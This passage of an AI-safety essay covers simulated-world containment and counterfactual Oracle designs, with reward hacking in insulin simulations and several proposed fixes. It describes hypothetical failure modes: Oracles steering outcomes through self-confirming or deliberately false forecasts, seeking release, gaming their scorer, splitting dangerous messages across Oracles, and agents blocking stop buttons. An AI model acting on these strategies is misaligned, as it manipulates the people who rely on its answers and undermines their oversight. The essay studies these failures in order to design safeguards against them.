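Newer simulators also have gaps. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) uses an open-source one that omits illness and hydration, both of which affect blood sugar. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator in which the AI only makes recommendations, and what happens next depends partly on whether the patient complies. Armstrong's simulated patient is obedient, so a treatment of forty pills a day at exact times might work every time in the simulation but fail for most real patients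 at home.

In the clearest recent case of an AI exploiting a diabetes simulation, the flaw was in the AI's goal rather than in the simulated biology. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that controls a simulated patient's insulin and is rewarded mainly for keeping down the cost of insulin and hospital visits. Optimising that reward lowers costs but does not minimise the patient's overall health risk. This is much like the 2018 objection. Anyone would take for granted that a diabetes treatment should keep the patient healthy, but the reward counted health only to the extent that illness cost money.

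The proof, the proteins and the insulin doses are evidence about whether a cure found in simulation would work on real people, but they don't show whether the AI's goal is safe. Nobody gave these systems a goal about an abstract room, and whether a protein binds doesn't depend on what its designer was trying to maximise.

### Cures that look good

When a treatment fails, the designers can patch the room and run it again, but they can only patch faults that somebody sees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 possible treatments satisfy the designers' first definition of a cure. Twenty are sound, 40 do harm that the reviewers can't detect, and 940 do harm that they can. If the AI is equally likely to return any of them, it has a 2 percent chance of returning a sound one. Once the designers have patched the definition to exclude all 940, the chance rises to a third. Further patching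 can't raise it, because the reviewers can't detect the harm done by the other 40.

Some of the 40 may even look better than the sound treatments, perhaps because they shrink the tumour faster and do their damage years later. Designers who keep adjusting the room until they like the results will tend to end up with an unsound one. Armstrong has the same worry about evolving an AI with a fitness function based on what people approve of.

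Holding some tests back would help. People who took no part in the patching could test the final treatment in ways the designers had never considered. But if the treatment fails and the designers use that failure to revise the room, that test has become part of the patching, and they need a new one.

Tests of the AI itself are even less reassuring, so Armstrong would not release it just because it behaved well in the room. It has little opportunity to behave badly there, with no money to steal and nobody to deceive except one patient who already does as they are told. People can also introduce a new drug gradually, first in tissue and then in a few volunteers, and withdraw it if it does harm, but they may be unable to withdraw a superintelligence. Bad behaviour in the room is more informative than good behaviour, and Armstrong suggests using virtual worlds to collect examples of how AIs go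 wrong.

### The patient in the room

The first commenter on the cancer post objected that if an excellent simulation of a human with cancer is conscious, Armstrong had created "a very good torture chamber, complete with mad vivisectionist AI". Another comment called it disturbing that anyone would consider feeding a simulated human to an unfriendly AI. Armstrong had tagged the post with "upload" and "whole_brain_emulation", so he probably didn't have a brain-dead patient in mind.

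Armstrong replied that he hadn't considered this. He said cancer was only the first example to occur to him, and people could find safer ones. He thought torture was very unlikely, though the patient might die painfully. He also knew some people who might be willing to go through with it if it cured cancer worldwide. The critic conceded that "torture" was a loose word, but pointed out that an AI without explicit instructions to use anaesthetic could cause long periods of intense pain.

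The volunteers are Armstrong's best answer, since people do accept pain and danger in medical trials, but those people can leave. The simulated patient would remember agreeing but have no way out of the room, and would be reset for every new attempt with no memory of the earlier ones. The patient's obedience makes this worse, because the designers have made the patient unable to refuse a treatment and therefore unable to withdraw consent to it.

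The AI may also simulate many more patients than people ever see. To choose between two series of commands, it has to estimate what each would do to the patient, and the most direct way is to simulate both. If it compared a million treatments this way, a million copies of the patient would undergo them, most without being cured, before anyone saw a result. The AI might find shortcuts that avoid simulating a whole person, but its goal doesn't reward this. The designers could subtract points for pain, but they would then need a definition of pain as good as their definition of a cure. If they measured pain by screams, for example, the AI could avoid the penalty by paralysing the patient.

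In 2016 Armstrong advised keeping human-like minds out of the virtual world because an AI might learn to manipulate them, but the advice also protects the simulated patient. The drug search needs only molecules, and a virtual room could contain a tumour and a set of organs without a brain that feels anything. But such a room can't show whether a treatment destroys memory or causes unbearable pain, so real volunteers would have to find that out. Adding a faithful simulation of a brain would show these effects in the model, but it would also create someone with a strong claim against being put there.

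Leaving out the brain does less to make the AI's solutions safe. Armstrong warns that the more closely a virtual world resembles the real one, the more likely the AI is to produce something that is also dangerous in the real world, or even dangerous to look at. Accurately simulated cells would be enough for the AI to design the lethal flu virus, even without simulated minds.

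## Counterfactual Oracles: answering as if nobody will read the answer

The fictional patient keeps an AI's goal away from real people because the goal refers to nothing real. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead proposes a counterfactual Oracle, which answers questions about the real world but earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

The Counterfactual Oracle proposal starts from a deliberately pessimistic model of an ordinary Oracle, in which at least one possible answer would get the Oracle released, perhaps much later. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an intelligent Oracle gives that answer whatever the question was. People could remove this incentive by always shutting the Oracle down before they read anything, because it could then get no reward from later events. But it would also get no reward for a useful answer,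 so it would have no reason to produce one.

### One episode

Suppose somebody wants to predict a company's share price three months from now. The Oracle gives a number, o, and a random process decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. Usually it doesn't, and the Oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the number. If E occurs, nobody ever sees the number. An automated system stores it, waits three months, looks up the price in a source the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the Oracle according to how close the number was to that price.

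The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, I_E is 1 if an erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of F. Squared error with a minus sign, S = −(F − o)², is one example. If the price will be 10 or 20 with equal probability, a forecast of 15 always misses by 5 and scores −25. A forecast of 10 is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, so it scores −50 on average.

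Let m and v be the mean and variance of the price given that an erasure occurs. The Oracle's expected reward is −P(E) × (v + (m − o)²). The Oracle can't change m or v, because nobody reads o when E occurs. Its best answer is therefore o = m, usually written o = E(F|E), which is the price to expect if nobody reads the forecast. An answer that would frighten investors doesn't increase the Oracle's reward, because investors see it only in episodes where the reward is zero.

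The probability P(E) scales the reward without changing the best answer, so erasures can be rare. If the Oracle has to learn, they can't be too rare, because it gets feedback only from erasures. At one erasure in a hundred episodes, a thousand scored forecasts require about 100,000 questions. The Oracle must also be unable to influence the random process, because under the squared-error rule every imperfect forecast that is scored lowers its reward, which gives it an incentive to prevent erasures altogether.

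### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the profits run from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the forecast is published, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast.

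The company would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, so a perfect counterfactual Oracle forecasts 6. Once people publish that number, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An Oracle looking for a self-confirming forecast, one that comes true after people read it, would need x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so it would forecast 10.5.

During training, the network's squared error fell to zero in erasure episodes but not in published ones. The profit rule implies that even a perfect counterfactual Oracle would have an average squared error of about 19 in published episodes, because every published profit is 1.3 times the forecast. More training would not help, since the network has already learned to predict the profit when nobody reads the forecast. The experiment is good evidence about what the Oracle's answers mean, but it provides little evidence about safety, because a small network that outputs one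 number has no way to escape and does no planning.

A forecast of 10.5 would have been right, so 6 looks like a poor answer. But self-confirming forecasts become a problem when more than one is possible. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted Oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so the Oracle is choosing what happens.

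An Oracle scored on its published forecasts may choose one that is bad for people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the outcome is more predictable. Suppose an Oracle can make either a 50 percent or a 90 percent forecast of some event accurate by publishing it. Its expected squared error is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so it prefers the second even if the event is a war. The counterfactual Oracle has no such preference because its published forecasts do not affect its reward.

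### What can spoil the answer

The Oracle's reward is a score recorded in a real machine, so the automated scoring system has to resist manipulation. Restricting the output to a single number helps a good deal, because it leaves little room to exploit a bug in the scorer. The Oracle might also have an incentive to acquire more computing power to make better forecasts, as a commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post warned. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design does not address this, because they assume a perfect box that lets the Oracle affect the world only through its answers.

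People also have to find out the true answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment without having seen the forecast. For an untried cancer drug, that could mean giving it to patients whom a warning might have spared. If doctors skip the tests that look dangerous, the Oracle gets no feedback on the drugs for which a warning would matter most.

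Impatience causes a further problem. When an erasure hides the first Oracle's answer, people may ask a second Oracle. The first Oracle can anticipate this, so its best forecast describes a world in which people read the second one's answer. It gives E(F|E₁) instead of E(F|E₁, E₂), the value to expect if erasures hide both answers. Rubi and Johannes add that people who badly want an answer will also rephrase the question and ask the same Oracle again, which has a similar effect.

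This can happen even if everyone follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine two laboratories that each ask a counterfactual Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. In the company example, if one Oracle expects the other to publish 6, it should forecast 7.8. The other should respond to 7.8 with 8.88, and so on until both reach 10.5. That is the self-confirming forecast that the erasures were meant to avoid. The laboratories could prevent this by agreeing to share a single random draw that hid both answers at once.

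Like the AI in the sealed room, the Oracle must have no goals that extend to later runs. Otherwise it could give a slightly worse forecast now to get easier questions later, and asking a counterfactual question would not protect against this. Shutting the Oracle down after each answer is meant to prevent such goals, though a trained system might still acquire one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth Oracle, which, unlike the counterfactual Oracle, is rewarded for answers that people read. It can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no". It works best when reading the answer doesn't change which answer is correct. Splitting a long answer between several such Oracles is risky unless people can check and reward each part before asking for the next. Even if 5-bit messages are safe, two Oracles that each supply half of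 a 10-bit answer could together produce a dangerous message.

### Predicting without a reward

Paul Christiano asked whether the counterfactual design needed a utility function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it doesn't, and can work with a sequence predictor instead. A sequence predictor receives a history of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the designers erase its prediction and add a special symbol, e, to the history. For every prediction, they ask for the best one given the history followed by e, as though that prediction were about to be erased.

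Armstrong thinks such a prediction is easier to interpret than a self-confirming one, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. People who don't understand the world well have no idea where a self-confirming prediction might lie. They can also ask for both predictions and compare them. For the company above, the answers would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap of 4.5 would show them that publishing a forecast has a large effect. A large gap doesn't prove that the predictor is trying to manipulate anyone, since an honest warning about a bank could also produce one.

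Rubi and Johannes distinguish two properties that are easily confused. A counterfactual Oracle predicts a world that its prediction does not influence, while a consequence-blind Oracle chooses its prediction without considering the effects. Somebody who says whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight is talking about a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress their friends. Similarly, an Oracle could answer a question about a world where nobody reads its answer, but choose its words for their effect on real readers.

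The 2017 reward gives an Oracle no reason to do this, but as with the room, training might still produce an Oracle that does. Old data contains no cases in which the Oracle's prediction changed the outcome, so its scores on that data can't show whether it has learned to ignore its influence or to use it. Rubi and Johannes consider consequence-blindness ideal, but they don't expect it to arise by default and don't know how to train for it. Online training with random erasures helps because it includes questions on which a published answer would have changed the outcome.

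They also consider a stronger counterfactual, in which the Oracle doesn't exist. People in that world would have a strong reason to build one and ask it the same question. Designers could rule out all Oracles, but the answer would describe a world much less like ours, and nobody could produce training examples from that world.

### Holtman's planning world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) moves the erasure out of the real world. His agents use real observations to build a model that predicts what will happen next. The designers deliberately alter this model to create what he calls the planning world. The agent works out which action would be best in the planning world, then takes that action in the real world.

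Holtman uses this method for a stop button. Pressing the button stops the agent in the real world but does nothing in the planning world, so the agent sees no direct benefit in preventing people from pressing it. It can still have an indirect incentive to do so. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping make them, and might expect the threat to work better if it first blocked access to the button. Holtman therefore treats the method as one safeguard among several.

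Armstrong's version of the counterfactual Oracle can only display text on a screen. In its planning world, people see a blank screen whatever answer the Oracle picks. The Oracle chooses the answer that best predicts what happens to those people, and the real screen displays it. For the company in the earlier example, the Oracle calculates that a blank screen leads to a profit of 6, so it displays 6. Real investors read the number, and the company makes 7.8.

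Since people never have to hide a real answer, they don't have to wait for random erasures or throw away useful forecasts. But the Oracle may have no experience of the situation it has to predict. If real people always see an answer, its record contains no blank screens. Holtman suggests using occasions when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about this one than a blank screen would. Random erasures, which he interprets as a kind of exploration, would also supply the missing examples. Without either, an error about how people behave when they get no answer could go uncorrected for a long time. If people in the planning world ask a second Oracle whenever they see a blank screen, that causes trouble here too.

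### Criticism and alternatives since 2025

Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, is a system that would predict events without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts the idea of asking it what would happen if its output were deleted at once. The paper also notes a difficulty like the one that a flipped bit causes for an AI certain of its sandbox, because if the deletion contradicts everything in the training data, any answer is as valid as any other. As a precaution, it proposes having a second copy of the system assess whether showing people the answer would cause harm.

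Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who asks an Oracle for a forecast is going to read it, so an answer that assumes nobody reads it "describes the wrong world". The example of the 26 companies supports this, because the published forecasts stay wrong however long the Oracle trains. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the question. It matters to an investor, who wants to know what a company will actually earn. It matters less to a city asking about floods, which wants to know what will happen if it does nothing so that it can try to prevent it.

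Heitzig would rather have the Oracle report a set of values. In his main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct if reported, so an Oracle that picks one of them is making a decision about her company. Heitzig asks for the smallest set that meets two conditions. The set must contain the probability that results no matter how readers narrow it down before acting, and every value in it must result from some such narrowing. This rule is fixed in advance and determines the answer, so the Oracle doesn't choose between forecasts.

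When the Oracle reports an interval and reactions are well behaved, the interval runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-confirming forecast that repeated questioning would reach. For the company above, the interval is 6 to 10.5, the same two numbers Armstrong's comparison would give. The smallest set can also leave out possibilities that readers care about. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup, the chance of success with no answer is 0.4, and the smallest set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A more even-handed rule gives everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which includes all three forecasts but is too wide to help the founder much.

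LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, has moved towards asking about specific answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training questions of the form "how likely would this event be if you gave the answer q?", for different values of q. In the company example, a published forecast of 6 would lead to a result of 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would lead to 10.5. People could therefore see that 10.5 is self-confirming without the predictor having selected it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

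*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar approach mathematically. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, and the predictor treats its own published answer as something set from outside. If several answers would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them much. It remains to be seen whether real training meets these assumptions.

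Another option is for the Oracle to forecast what would follow from each action the reader might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Suppose officials act if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half, and their action always prevents it. No single forecast can be right, because officials will prevent the outbreak if the forecast is high, and it will happen if the forecast is low. But the Oracle can correctly say that an outbreak is certain if officials don't act and impossible if they do.

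This again gives the Oracle a reason to lie. Hudson retells an older example in which a decision-maker wants an outcome that action A produces half the time and action B a quarter of the time. If the Oracle reports honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and the Oracle's expected score under a logarithmic scoring rule is −0.69. If it claims that A works only 20 percent of the time, the decision-maker takes B, and the Oracle's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict. Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete by subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. Steering people to a more predictable action then helps the rivals just as much, so it gives no advantage. In toy experiments, this training improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

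Accuracy alone would not be enough to decide which forecast people should want. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it is always possible to find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the forecasts change the outcomes, but that these forecasts are not always desirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can be accurate because it caused the failure.

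### The three designs compared

| | Fictional patient | Counterfactual Oracle | Planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the goal refers to | The abstract room | The real world when an erasure hides the answer | An altered model of the real world |
| Where the correct answer comes from | Calculation within the model | Measurement after an erasure event | The agent's own learned predictions |
| What must be modelled exactly | The body and the disease, as far as the cure depends on them | Nothing in advance, but the question and the scoring must be exact | How people behave when they see a blank screen |
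| Which questions people can ask | Design problems that fit inside the model | Questions that somebody will later settle by measurement | Questions about observable future events, including ones that nobody plans to measure |

The planning-world column describes Holtman's Oracle, whose predictions don't have to be perfect for its answer to be useful. An erasure event lets the counterfactual Oracle's answer be checked against real measurements, which can reveal its errors, but no number of runs in the room can check the model that way.

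The designs also do different jobs, since an AI working on the fictional patient could invent a drug, while a counterfactual Oracle could forecast how that drug would do in a test. If the AI produced 1,000 candidates, people asked the Oracle about each one separately, and each forecast had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being erased, they would have to test about ten drugs without seeing the forecasts. That would be a small burden if the tests were laboratory checks of whether a molecule binds to a protein, but a large one if they were trials on patients.
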